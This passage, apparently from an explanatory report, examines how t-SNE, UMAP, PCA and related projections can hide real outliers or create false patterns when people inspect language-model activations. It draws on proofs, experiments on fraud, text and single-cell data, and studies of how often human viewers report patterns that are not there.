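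One remedy is to raise the learning rate, which controls how far the dots move at each step. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) mention that Kobak and Berens recommend a high learning rate, but as general advice about t-SNE's limitations, not as a cure for isolated dots. The runs that Wattenberg and colleagues stopped early distorted whole clusters, not single dots. Neither source counts the ordinary points that an unfinished run leaves isolated in the picture, so it is unclear how often inspectors see them.

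### A limit on how isolated a dot can look

In a finished t-SNE picture, even the most extreme outlier can only be a limited distance from the other dots. Bergam and colleagues prove this using a measure they call the outlier number. For a point x₀, they find the widest empty gap that two parallel planes can mark out between x₀ and all the other points. They divide its width by the largest distance between any two of the other points, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1. The outlier number α(X) of a dataset X is the largest ratio over all choices of x₀.

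For example, if the other points span 10 units and x₀ is 20 units from their edge, its value is 2. A point surrounded by others has a value of 0.

Theorem 9 applies to any number of points n greater than 2 and any perplexity from 1 to n − 1. For every layout Y in which the forces balance,

α(Y) ≤ 3.266 + o(1),

where the last term shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof gives a limit of about 3.30 for 100 points and about 3.27 for large samples. The original data don't matter. An activation a million diameters away from the others has the same limit as any other.

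The proof compares attraction and repulsion on the outlying dot. As the shares of x₀ always add up to 1, its combined weights Pᵢ₀ total at least 1/(2n), however far away it is and even if no other point gives it any share. The matching total on the plane does depend on distance. If β is the diameter of the other dots and γ is the distance from the outlying dot to the nearest of them, then

Σ Q₀ᵢ ≤ 1 / (2 + (n − 2)(1 + γ²)/(1 + β²)).

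Take 1,000 dots, with β = 10 and γ = 50. The weights behind the attraction total at least 1/2,000, while those behind the repulsion total at most about 1/24,700, roughly a twelfth as much. All the other dots also lie in roughly the same direction, so their pulls add up instead of cancelling. The outlying dot must move inwards, which means the forces were not in balance. For large n, the full calculation gives the condition

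α⁴(1 + α²) / (2(1 + α)⁴) ≤ 2,

which fails once α exceeds about 3.27.

Bergam and colleagues trace this behaviour to a mismatch between the two sets of weights. Every activation has nearest neighbours, even if they are very far away, so t-SNE always gives it some strong weights. On the plane, two dots have a strong weight only if they are fairly close together. To match the strong weights from the data, t-SNE has to put the outlier close to at least a few other dots.

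A dot three diameters away from the rest would still be striking, so the theorem alone doesn't show that t-SNE hides outliers. In the researchers' experiments, however, t-SNE seldom produced outlier numbers above 0.2 and sometimes placed outliers in the middle of the other dots. The theorem concerns a single point in a finished layout, so it doesn't limit how far away an island can be. If one dot in a large t-SNE picture is more than about 3.3 diameters from all the others, the run has not converged, so the dot's distance is poor evidence that the activation is unusual.

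### Frauds in a crowd, and a thousand distant points

Bergam and colleagues tested what happens to real outliers, using a dataset of 284,807 financial transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. They sampled 5,050 of these 30-dimensional transactions, including 50 frauds. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the legitimate transactions, but t-SNE mixed them in. Someone looking for isolated dots in the t-SNE picture would have missed most of the frauds.

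All 50 frauds counted as outliers in the original data because each had an outlier value above zero relative to the legitimate transactions. This test is easy to pass in 30 dimensions, where nearly all of 5,000 points drawn from a Gaussian distribution would pass it. The PCA picture is better evidence that the frauds were different. Frauds also made up 1% of the sample, almost six times their share of the full dataset, so they should have been easier to find than they would be in practice.

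In another experiment, the researchers used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. A language model, RoBERTa, had turned each article into a vector with 1,024 dimensions. They added 1,100 artificial points from a Gaussian distribution centred on the articles, with a variance of 32. The articles had a diameter of about 1.5, so a third of all points now lay far outside their range. The t-SNE picture still showed the topics as clearly as before, with the distant points placed in the existing clusters. By contrast, adding 220 points close to the averages of the articles halved the picture's silhouette score.

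The distant points disappeared partly because their nearest neighbours were mostly articles, and t-SNE puts points next to their nearest neighbours. In many dimensions, points scattered in random directions at a distance L from a centre are about 1.4 L from one another but only about L from the articles near the centre. If the 1,100 points had all been in the same place, they would have been one another's nearest neighbours and would probably have formed an island.

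UMAP also hid distant points in the researchers' tests. It often placed them deep inside clusters, which sometimes made the clusters less distinct, while t-SNE usually placed them at the edges.

Both errors can occur in the same picture. An inspector may spend a day on 20 copies of a harmless prompt and never look at the one activation that is far from all the others in the original data.

### Two meanings of "outlier"

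Bergam and colleagues conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for detecting outliers. But Jeon and colleagues, in their review of how researchers use t-SNE and UMAP, list finding outliers among the tasks that suit both methods. They argue that both distinguish clearly between neighbours and non-neighbours, and so can separate outliers from clusters. They cite a user study in which they say t-SNE and UMAP outperformed PCA and other alternatives at this task.

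In that study, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, compared 12 projection methods on eight datasets of 151 to 1,083 points. Sixty participants, most of them graduate students in computer science, drew loops around groups of dots. They had four tasks:

- select all well-separated clusters
- select the cluster that contains a highlighted dot
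- select the cluster nearest to a highlighted one
- select the densest cluster

None of these tasks involves finding an outlier. Cashman and colleagues describe the study's tasks in the same way, and they attribute the task "discover outliers" to a different paper, by Nonato and Aupetit.

The task closest to finding outliers is the one with the highlighted dot. To make it hard, Xia and colleagues highlighted the point in each dataset with the lowest silhouette score in the original data, which tends to lie near the boundary of its cluster. They measured precision, the share of selected dots that belonged to the same class as the highlighted one. UMAP reached 85.8% and t-SNE 85.1%, against an average of 67% for all 12 methods. Both were significantly better than every linear method, including PCA.

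But every highlighted point belonged to a class, and that class was the correct answer, so participants could not score by recognising that a point belonged to no cluster. A method that pulls every outlier into the nearest cluster would not be penalised in this test, and could even do well, because tidy clusters are easy to select. The study therefore supports using t-SNE and UMAP to decide which cluster a borderline point belongs to, but it did not test whether they reveal points that are far from all clusters.

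The study's conditions were also easier than those an inspector faces. Xia and colleagues chose datasets whose classes at least one method could visibly separate. In a preliminary study, 20 other students, who were told the number and sizes of the classes, picked the setting for each method that showed the classes best. An inspector who doesn't know what groups to expect can't choose settings this way.

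The two sides largely mean different things by "outlier". Jeon and colleagues define the task as counting outliers or deciding whether a point is an outlier or a cluster member. They say analysts typically use it to check class labels by looking for points whose membership is uncertain. A handwritten 4 that looks like a 9 is an outlier in this sense, although it may be close to many other digits. For Bergam and colleagues, an outlier is a point separated from the rest of the data by a wide empty gap. t-SNE could be good at showing where the strange 4 belongs and still fail to show that another point is ten diameters away from the rest.

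Someone looking for anomalies may care about both, but Xia's study offers support only for the strange 4. Even there, t-SNE can mislead, as it did with Liu and colleagues' ambiguous photographs, because an item with uncertain membership doesn't reliably appear on the border.

In another experiment, reported in *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2017) showed 24 data analysts a picture with one highlighted dot and asked whether it was an outlier in the original data. The pictures came from eight datasets and two projection methods, classical multidimensional scaling and NeRV, so the experiment didn't directly test t-SNE or UMAP. The outlier was clearly separate from the nearest group of dots in only half of the pictures.

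The analysts answered the same questions with the plain picture and with an interactive version. When they pointed to a dot in the interactive version, the colours around the other dots showed how far those dots were from it in the original data. On the difficult questions about outliers, including points with the wrong class label, answers were 30 to 38% more accurate with the interactive version. Analysts also took about twice as long with it. They always saw the plain picture first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

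Heulot and colleagues picked the highlighted points from those that two outlier-detection algorithms had both identified. The test therefore mainly measures how often analysts overlook a real outlier that the picture doesn't separate from the rest, and provides little evidence about how often they would flag an ordinary point. The analysts were no more confident with the colours than without them, and across the experiment their confidence correlated only weakly with whether they were right.

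## Do PCA and other projection methods avoid the problem?

PCA avoids some of the artifacts of t-SNE and UMAP. It cannot split a continuous sheet into pieces, and in the experiment by Bergam and colleagues it kept most of the frauds visible. But PCA pictures can mislead in other ways, and no method can plot every high-dimensional dataset on a plane without misplacing some neighbours.

### What PCA keeps and discards

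PCA first subtracts the average activation from every activation. The variance of the activations along a direction u of length 1 is uᵀΣu, where Σ is their covariance matrix. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, and the second is the one with the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first. Both are eigenvectors of Σ, and their eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂ equal the variances along them. If the activations have m dimensions, a picture of these two components keeps the share (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + … + λₘ) of the total variance.

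The picture leaves out the remaining m − 2 directions, so two dots can never be farther apart than their activations, but they can be much closer. If a dot is far from all the others, its activation is at least that far from theirs. But overlapping dots are poor evidence that two activations are similar. For example, in a PCA picture of 3,450 human genotypes in the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, one group of people overlapped with others but was separate from them along the third component.

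The share of variance held by the plotted components indicates how much the picture leaves out. The review also applied PCA to 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, which a language model had turned into 768-dimensional vectors. Two components held only 6.6% of the variance and the picture was fuzzy, while t-SNE and UMAP showed clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. For data from 23,800 mouse brain cells, already reduced to 50 dimensions, two components held 49.1%.

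PCA can also make a weak separation look strong. Suppose 10,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions are independent noise with variance 1, except that half of them are shifted 10 units along a single direction. PCA would find this direction and show two distinct groups. In the original space, however, a typical distance is 90.5 within a group and 91.1 between groups, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.006. The groups are real, but the picture omits almost all of the noise around them.

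When the data vary about equally in every direction, PCA has little basis for choosing one. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, note that PCA of equidistant points amounts to a random projection, and that the resulting pictures show structure and outliers that are not in the data.

### A few enormous coordinates

In language models, the directions with the most variance may reflect only a few coordinates. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined so far has a few coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These massive activations occur at a single token position and hardly change with the input. The spike that Ning and colleagues measured at LLaMa's first token is probably an example.

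Suppose an inspector runs PCA on 10,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates. Each coordinate would have a variance of 1, except that ten of the activations come from first tokens and have a value of 8,000 in one coordinate. That coordinate then has a variance of about 64,000, while the variances of all the others add up to about 4,100, so ten values account for 94% of the total variance. In the picture, these ten activations appear as dots at one edge, and the other 9,990 form a tiny clump.

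The value of 8,000 is realistic, since *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around that size in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two principal components were enough to reach 50 to 90% of the variance. Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model, whose values never exceeded about 40, needed hundreds of components. Those low maximums seem to conflict with the claim that every model has massive activations. The choice of tokens might explain this, because a sample with few first tokens would miss most of the extreme values.

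Some coordinates are also unusually large across many tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first finding such outlier dimensions, in GPT-2, in 2021. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from massive activations, and they affect PCA differently. If a coordinate has nearly the same large value for every token, subtracting the average removes it. If the value varies from token to token, the first component may show little besides that coordinate.

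Massive activations are real but ordinary. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites evidence that they affect how the model distributes attention and that removing them can make the model worse. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they would disappear if models had a separate, protected channel for their answers. Models with 160 and 290 million parameters developed the same kind of outlier in that channel, again at the first token. The researchers interpret this as evidence that massive activations have a function.

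Park and colleagues, however, changed the training algorithm in 2025 and produced a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers. An inspector therefore can't assume that a group of distant dots is ordinary because another model has one, or that a model without one is faulty. Leaving out first tokens doesn't always solve the problem. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of multimodal models that found massive activations at uninformative sound and image tokens in the middle of the input.

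Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before PCA would prevent the large coordinate from dominating. In the example, that coordinate would contribute only 1/4,096 of the variance, and the ten dots would probably be hard to tell from the others. The same ten activations can therefore look extreme or ordinary depending on the choice of units.

### Regular curves from random data

A PCA plot can show a smooth curve even when the data has no meaningful trajectory. In a random walk, each activation equals the previous one plus an independent random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed in 2018 that the principal components of a long random walk in many dimensions are close to cosine waves. The k-th component accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first two account for about 61% and 15%. Over the whole walk, the first component traces half a cosine cycle and the second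 a full cycle. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other puts the points close to a parabola. Shinn described a related effect in 2023, in which PCA produces apparent oscillations from noise that is merely smooth over time or space. An inspector who plots slowly drifting activations in order could easily mistake such a curve for a sign of what the network is doing.

### Why random labels separate perfectly

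PCA ignores labels, but other projections use them to choose a direction. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, looks for directions along which the averages of labelled groups are far apart and each group varies little. In high dimensions, it can find such directions even if the labels are meaningless.

Suppose an inspector has 200 prompts and tosses a coin to label each one "suspicious" or "normal". To separate the two groups, the inspector needs a direction w with

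w · xᵢ = yᵢ for every prompt i,

where xᵢ is the prompt's activation and yᵢ is 1 for suspicious prompts and −1 for normal ones. This is a system of 200 equations with 4,096 unknowns, one for each coordinate of w. If the activations are in general position, here meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for every choice of labels. One solution is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the activations. Along this direction, every suspicious prompt lies at exactly 1 and every normal prompt at exactly −1. The same is possible for each of the 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways to label the prompts.

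In a plane, a straight line can split three points into two groups in every possible way, as long as they don't all lie on one line. With four points at the corners of a square, no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The limit grows with the dimension, and in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can split up to 4,097 points in every possible way. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that even with twice as many points as dimensions, a flat boundary through the origin can produce half of all possible splits.

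An approximate solution to the equations is enough to separate the prompts. If the activations are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, the inspector can compute w by adding up the suspicious activations, subtracting the normal ones and dividing by 4,096. When projected onto w, each suspicious prompt lies close to 1 and each normal prompt close to −1, because its own activation is part of the sum. The other 199 activations add random noise with a standard deviation of only about √(199/4,096), or 0.22, so the picture would almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly. A new prompt's activation isn't part of the sum, so it would land around 0, whatever its label.

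Real activations can be harder to separate. No projection can separate two identical activations with opposite labels. If almost all variation lies in 20 directions, separating 200 randomly labelled prompts requires magnifying tiny differences in the remaining directions, which many programs penalize. But inspectors often have far fewer prompts than dimensions, so clean separation along a direction chosen using the labels is weak evidence that the labels mean anything. The same effect probably explains much of the clarity of a published picture of gene activity in groups of wasps.

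### What no flat picture can preserve

A better projection method can't solve every problem. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved that almost all neighbourhood structures are impossible to draw faithfully in a fixed number of dimensions once there are enough points. They represent a dataset as a graph with a link between each pair of neighbours. For a number α between 0 and 2, a picture α-preserves the graph if there is a distance r such that

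- linked dots are less than r apart, and
- unlinked dots are at least αr apart.

At α = 1, a viewer could recover the whole graph by linking every pair of dots closer than r. At smaller values of α, some unlinked pairs may be closer together than some linked pairs. The distances between unlinked dots can otherwise be arbitrarily wrong.

Even this modest requirement can fail with seven points. Suppose one activation is a neighbour of six others, none of which are neighbours of one another. At α = 1, all six dots must be less than r from the central dot but at least r from each other. Two of the six must form an angle of 60 degrees or less at the centre, which puts them less than r apart, so at most five dots can fit. Such central points are common in high-dimensional data.

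Theorem 8 of Snoeck and colleagues turns this crowding into a general bound. For n ≥ 82 points, all but a fraction 2^(−n/5) of all possible graphs need a dimension of at least

d ≥ (log n − 2 log 2) / (2 log(8/α)).

The proof uses the fact that, in a typical graph, any two points are either linked or share a neighbour, so all dots must be less than 2r apart. The picture can then be covered with small balls of radius αr/2. Any two dots in the same ball are less than αr apart, so they must be linked. But a typical graph has no group of more than about 2√n points that are all linked, so the cover needs at least √n/2 balls. In d dimensions, (8/α)^d balls are enough. For a fixed d, √n/2 exceeds this number once n is large enough, so no such picture can exist.

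The theorem measures dimension by how many balls of half the size are needed to cover a ball, and a plane has dimension 3 by this measure. At α = 1, the formula therefore rules out a plane only when there are more than about a million points. Snoeck and colleagues prove a much stronger bound for ordinary Euclidean space, n/15 − 1/4, which rules out a plane once there are about 50 points.

"Almost all" here refers to graphs chosen uniformly at random, in which each pair of points has a 50% chance of a link. With 10,000 points, each would have about 5,000 neighbours, compared with 15 in UMAP's default setting. The paper also gives a bound for random graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, but for 16 neighbours and α = 1, it rules out a plane only above roughly 20 million points. Real activations also don't form random graphs, because two neighbours of the same activation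 are often neighbours of each other. Some non-random graphs, such as chains, rings and fully linked groups, are easy to preserve in a few dimensions.

A picture can be unfaithful even when the data has pronounced clusters. In a random model of clustered data, the dimension required for a faithful picture still typically grows with the number of points, unless all members of each cluster are neighbours and α is at most 1. This is consistent with the proofs that t-SNE can display well-separated clusters, because a picture can put every point in the right cluster and still give it the wrong neighbours.

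In the slides *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, Verma also argues that a method needs d ≥ log k / log(1/ρ) dimensions to show every possible division into k clusters with gaps of at least a fraction ρ of the picture's width. For a two-dimensional picture with gaps of 10%, this rules out more than 100 clusters, but it does not rule out five.

The results of Snoeck and colleagues apply to PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and any future method, but by their standard a projection fails if it misplaces even one pair. The results don't show what share of neighbourhoods a plane can preserve, so the amount of error in a picture of real data has to be measured.

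### The dispute over single-cell data

Biologists have argued about this most, because they routinely use such pictures to study gene activity in individual cells. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbours in t-SNE and UMAP pictures, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. PCA pictures sometimes had even higher distances than the t-SNE and UMAP pictures.

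The pictures also distorted larger structures. The researchers ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings in the pictures had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data. They also found groups of three to eight cells that were all equally close together and others that were all equally far apart. Both kinds looked equally scattered in a UMAP picture.

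Another of Chari and Pachter's tests is especially relevant to an inspector who compares two sets of prompts. They merged two collections of pancreatic cells with two different methods, and both mixed the collections to a similar degree in the merged data. In UMAP pictures, however, one mixture looked thorough and the other looked like a failure. UMAP could also make noise look normal. When they added uniformly distributed random points to an existing UMAP picture of cells, the points took on a structure similar to that of the cells.

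They concluded that such pictures do more harm than good in exploratory analysis. To illustrate how arbitrary they considered the pictures, they trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a picture preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant roughly matched or beat t-SNE and UMAP, and PCA did best.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these results in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* but objected to the choice of measures. They also measured how well each picture preserved neighbours and cell types, because t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve distances. The table gives their results for the same three datasets.

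| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cell type when predicted from nearby dots | over 90% | under 62% |
| True 10 nearest neighbours preserved | 15–40% | under 5% |

The two sides largely agree that even in the better pictures, most of the dots closest to a cell's dot do not represent its nearest neighbours in the original data. Lause and colleagues argue that these dots still tend to represent similar cells, which is enough to recognize cell types. Switching to PCA would preserve even fewer neighbours, since it kept fewer than one in twenty.

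Researchers disagree about what a picture should show. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores in t-SNE and UMAP pictures than in the original data. They suggest that high-dimensional distances are uninformative and perhaps not worth preserving. Bergam and colleagues regard the exaggerated separation as a failure. It helps people see cell types that are real, but it can mislead an inspector who doesn't know whether any groups exist.

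The reply doesn't settle that problem. Its cell-type labels came from earlier clustering of the same kind of data, so the researchers repeated the comparison on simulated data with known classes and reached the same conclusion. But all their datasets contained classes, so the measures show how well the methods display existing groups, not how often they create false ones.

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* largely supports the reply. Its authors include Kobak, who co-wrote the reply, and McInnes, who co-developed UMAP, so it is not an independent assessment. In their tests on four datasets, t-SNE preserved neighbours best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, did best on large-scale distances. They report that pictures helped them and others discover duplicated samples, wrong labels and a cluster of retracted papers. But they advise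 researchers to test every pattern independently and never to base a definitive claim on a picture.

### What newer methods repair

Several methods address particular weaknesses of t-SNE and UMAP. densMAP adds a term to UMAP's objective that rewards matching the local densities in the original data, so a dispersed cluster should look more dispersed than a tight one. PaCMAP, from *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, also pulls together pairs of points that are moderately far apart, to preserve more of the large-scale arrangement. UMATO first arranges a small set of representative points and then places the others around them.

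Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset that was originally two-dimensional. densMAP and UMATO reproduced its distances and densities better than t-SNE and UMAP did. This is a fair test of whether a method distorts data unnecessarily. But because two dimensions can represent this dataset without distortion, the result provides little evidence about activations with thousands of dimensions.

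An inspector who uses one of these methods can reasonably trust cluster sizes and large-scale positions more, but the limits on preserving neighbourhoods still apply.

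## How often do people report patterns that are not there?

Even a picture that preserves every distance can lead to false anomaly reports, because people see patterns in random arrangements. Psychologists call this tendency apophenia, a term the psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined in 1958 in his work on the early stages of schizophrenia. With dots on a plane, it usually takes the form of the clustering illusion, in which people assume that clumps in a random arrangement must have a common cause.

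Experiments with ordinary charts have found error rates from about 20% to over 70%, partly because the researchers counted different things. None of the experiments used activations, so the rates are better evidence of what causes errors than of how often people inspecting pictures of activations make them.

### Clumps without a cause

A classic demonstration comes from the Second World War, when many people believed that German flying bombs were hitting London in clusters. In 1946, the actuary R. D. Clarke divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted the hits in each. The area had received 537 bombs, an average of 0.932 per square. If every bomb was equally likely to land in any square, the expected number of squares with k hits is

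576 · e^(−0.932) · 0.932ᵏ / k!

| Hits in a square | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares expected by chance | 227 | 211 | 99 | 31 | 7 | 2 |
| Squares counted | 229 | 211 | 93 | 35 | 7 | 1 |

There were clusters of hits, with three or more in 43 squares and none in 229, but chance alone would have produced almost the same numbers.

Suppose a two-dimensional projection contains 10,000 dots placed at random, and someone divides it into 10,000 equal cells. On average, about 3,700 cells would be empty and about 37 would contain five or more dots. A viewer could find plenty of gaps and dense spots, all of them due to chance.

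People tend to expect chance to look more even than it does. *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics* (Garg and Wang, 2022), a set of lecture slides, summarizes an experiment with a roulette wheel. After a run of one outcome, participants tended to predict a different one, as if the outcomes had to balance out within a few spins. But they expected a run of successes in their own predictions to continue. Both habits could affect an inspector. Someone who expects random dots to spread evenly will think that a clump needs an explanation, and someone whose last three flags were correct may trust the fourth too much.

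### An experiment with known answers

To count false reports, researchers need data in which they know which patterns are real. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues generated such data and asked 28 university students to explore it (*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, 2018).

One dataset described people's sleep and had 10 attributes, such as hours of sleep, stress and fitness. The other described shoppers and had 12. The researchers built in half as many relationships as there were attributes, five in the sleep data and six in the shopping data. They randomly chose which pairs of attributes to correlate and whether each correlation was positive or negative. They drew the remaining attributes independently of one another. The data came in two sizes and resembled real samples closely enough to look plausible.

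After a tutorial, the students dragged attributes onto a canvas to make charts, filtered them and wrote down any observations they considered reliable. They thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers recorded their eye movements. The students then watched the recording and explained what they had been comparing.

The researchers translated every note into a precise claim about an average, a variance, the shape of a distribution, a ranking or a correlation. For example, one student wrote that people over 55 seemed to sleep less on average than younger people, and the researchers turned this into a comparison of two means. They scored correlations by checking whether they had built them into the model that generated the data. They tested the other types of claim on 100 million new records from the same model, since chance has almost no influence in such a large sample.

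Over 60% of the 155 reported insights were wrong. These insights included claims that there was no difference or relationship. Among the claims that there was a difference or relationship, an average of over 73% were false. This second figure is more comparable to the share of anomaly flags that are false.

The participants had a hard task, because most of what they could have reported was false. The ten sleep attributes form 45 pairs, and only five of these had a built-in relationship, so someone who picked pairs at random and reported them as correlated would have been wrong about 89% of the time. It is therefore misleading to call a 60% error rate worse than tossing a coin, as a student reviewer does in Garg and Wang's slides.

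Zgraggen and colleagues then tried three ways to filter the claims with statistical tests. All three used a significance level of 5%, but the share of false discoveries differed:

- 11% when they tested each claim on the data that had suggested it
- 4.6% when they tested each claim on newly generated data
- 6% when they used the original data but corrected for every comparison the student had made

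The first method failed to reach 5% because the students had selected their claims by looking at the same data. They had also made comparisons that they never wrote down, about 22 per student on average according to the recordings and interviews, on top of the five or six that each reported. With 28 comparisons and a 5% error rate, a student would find between one and two false patterns on average even if the data contained no real patterns.

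The third method needs no new data, but someone has to know about all the unreported comparisons. The researchers needed eye tracking and interviews to reconstruct them. An inspector who has scrolled through pictures for an afternoon could hardly list them all from memory.

Neither a background in statistics nor experience with charts correlated significantly with accuracy. With so few participants, most of them novices, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of expertise. A false report can also misdirect later analysis. One participant wrongly concluded that people who fall asleep faster sleep better, and spent the rest of the session looking for things that affect how quickly people fall asleep.

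### Paying people for correct decisions

The students had nothing to lose by reporting a false pattern. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue that a high error rate is hard to interpret under these conditions, because participants may try to report as much as possible. In their own online experiment, they paid people according to the quality of their decisions.

Each participant played a manager who supervises stores in several sales regions. Each region had 200 stores, but only 20 had reported their profits. From these 20, participants had to decide whether the average store in the region made a profit. They did this 30 times, each time seeing 12, 16 or 20 regions at once, with one graph per region. One group saw only dots for the individual stores. A second group saw a 50% confidence interval and a third saw a probability curve, both of which show how uncertain an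 estimate is.

The researchers compared the participants with two statistical strategies. The first tests each region separately without correcting for the number of tests. The second, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false discoveries. For a 5% limit, it sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 · k/m, where k is its position in the list. It accepts that result and all those before it.

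Suppose the four smallest p-values for 20 regions are 0.001, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. All four regions would pass separate tests at the 0.05 level. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits for them are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so only the first region passes that procedure.

People who saw intervals or curves did better on average than the uncorrected tests, but worse than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They seem to have become somewhat more careful when judging many graphs. People who saw only dots did worse than the uncorrected tests, even though they too had money at stake. An ordinary t-SNE or UMAP picture also shows only dots, without indicating how uncertain their positions are.

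In *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, Hullman and Gelman (2021) describe a related problem with analysis software in general. Designers often try to make patterns as easy to see as possible, for instance by showing averages by default, which can cause analysts to overlook variation and uncertainty.

### Why the error rates differ so much

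Sarma and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Battle and Heer, in which people used the charting program Tableau to answer specific questions. One question was which of four aircraft parts appeared to be damaged most often. About 20% of the answers were wrong, and Battle and Heer concluded that their participants were cautious analysts.

Much of the difference between Battle and Heer's result and Zgraggen's comes from how errors were measured. Battle and Heer counted wrong answers as a share of all answers, while a false discovery rate counts false reports as a share of reported patterns only. Suppose people look at 100 charts, 10 of which contain a real pattern. They notice 8 of the 10 and also report a pattern in 18 of the other 90. They have made 20 mistakes in 100 decisions, so their error rate is 20%, but 18 of their 26 reports are false, so their false discovery rate is 69%. The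 same performance can therefore produce a figure close to either study's result, depending on the measure.

The tasks also differed. People choosing among a few possible answers have a reason to compare them carefully, while people asked to report anything reliable are encouraged to keep searching until something stands out. Battle and Heer suggested that their lower rate might be due to more focused questions and participants with more experience of data. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference affected the rates.

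An inspector who looks through projections for anything odd has a task much more like that of Zgraggen's students. The consequences of errors may differ, though. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who monitor a system may reasonably prefer investigating a few false alarms to missing an important event. A high share of false flags therefore does not prove that an inspector is careless.

### What people saw before

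People's judgement of a picture also depends on what they looked at earlier. *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization*, by Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair, reports five studies of this effect from 2016 and 2017, with data from 726 participants in total. Participants judged how separable two coloured classes of dots were.

An earlier picture can affect how people view later ones in two ways. In priming, it makes similar pictures easier to recognize, without the viewer noticing. In anchoring, it becomes the standard for later judgements. Anchoring can affect people even if someone has told them about the anchor.

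The first study used real data and gave unclear results. The second was used to find suitable pictures, and showed that the distance between the centres of the two classes predicts people's judgements well. In the third, people who had just seen clearly separable classes judged an ambiguous picture differently from people who had not. In the fourth, seeing a single picture was enough to change later judgements.

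In the last study, 64 people made 28,544 usable judgements, or about 446 each. The previous picture influenced each judgement about 7% as much as the current one did. Moving the two classes 10 units farther apart in the previous picture would have roughly the same effect as moving them 0.7 units farther apart in the current one.

An effect of this size could decide a borderline case, though it won't make anyone see two clusters in an even cloud of dots. If someone looks through a network's layers in order, their opinion of layer 20 may depend partly on layer 19, so two inspectors who start at opposite ends could flag different layers. The studies tested dots coloured by class, however, and the effect could be larger or smaller for uncoloured dots.

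### A preference for clear clusters

Two studies cited by Jeon and colleagues, one by Morariu and colleagues and one by Doh and colleagues, found that people favour projections with clearly separated clusters. This preference is natural because such pictures are easy to describe. But t-SNE and UMAP can exaggerate separation, so viewers may prefer the least faithful picture.

The preference matters because users choose the settings of t-SNE and UMAP. Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners, six of them visual analytics researchers and six from fields such as computer vision, chemistry and bioinformatics. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a picture that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated groups. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did.

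The practitioners also had little reason to look for alternatives. Fellow researchers had recommended t-SNE or UMAP to five of them, and one of the five admitted using UMAP on an adviser's suggestion without verifying it. Two had asked ChatGPT. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticize a less familiar method.

The interviews followed a review of 136 papers on visual analytics, the use of interactive pictures to analyse data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. The choice of projection method was unexplained in 44% of the papers. Almost none listed the settings used, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a clump might come from a very low perplexity.

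Jeon and colleagues define misuse as applying a method to a task it does not suit, such as using a t-SNE picture to judge the distance between clusters. By this definition, t-SNE was misused most often, while UMAP was misused in the largest share of its uses. About half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also at least partly unsuitable. The pattern persisted when the researchers left out papers from before 2016 and 2019, the years two well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared.

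These figures show that unsuitable uses are common, but not how often they lead to false conclusions, because a researcher can misjudge a distance and still be right about the data. The count also depends on which uses the reviewers considered suitable. They considered t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding outliers, which is disputed.

Jeon and colleagues also asked eight experts on projection methods why the warnings had so little effect. Five blamed the convenience of t-SNE and UMAP software, since alternatives are harder to find and run. Two suggested that people may be inherently biased towards well-separated clusters. One was certain that misuse was producing false positives somewhere at the time, but none of the eight estimated how many.

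### A disputed map of human genomes

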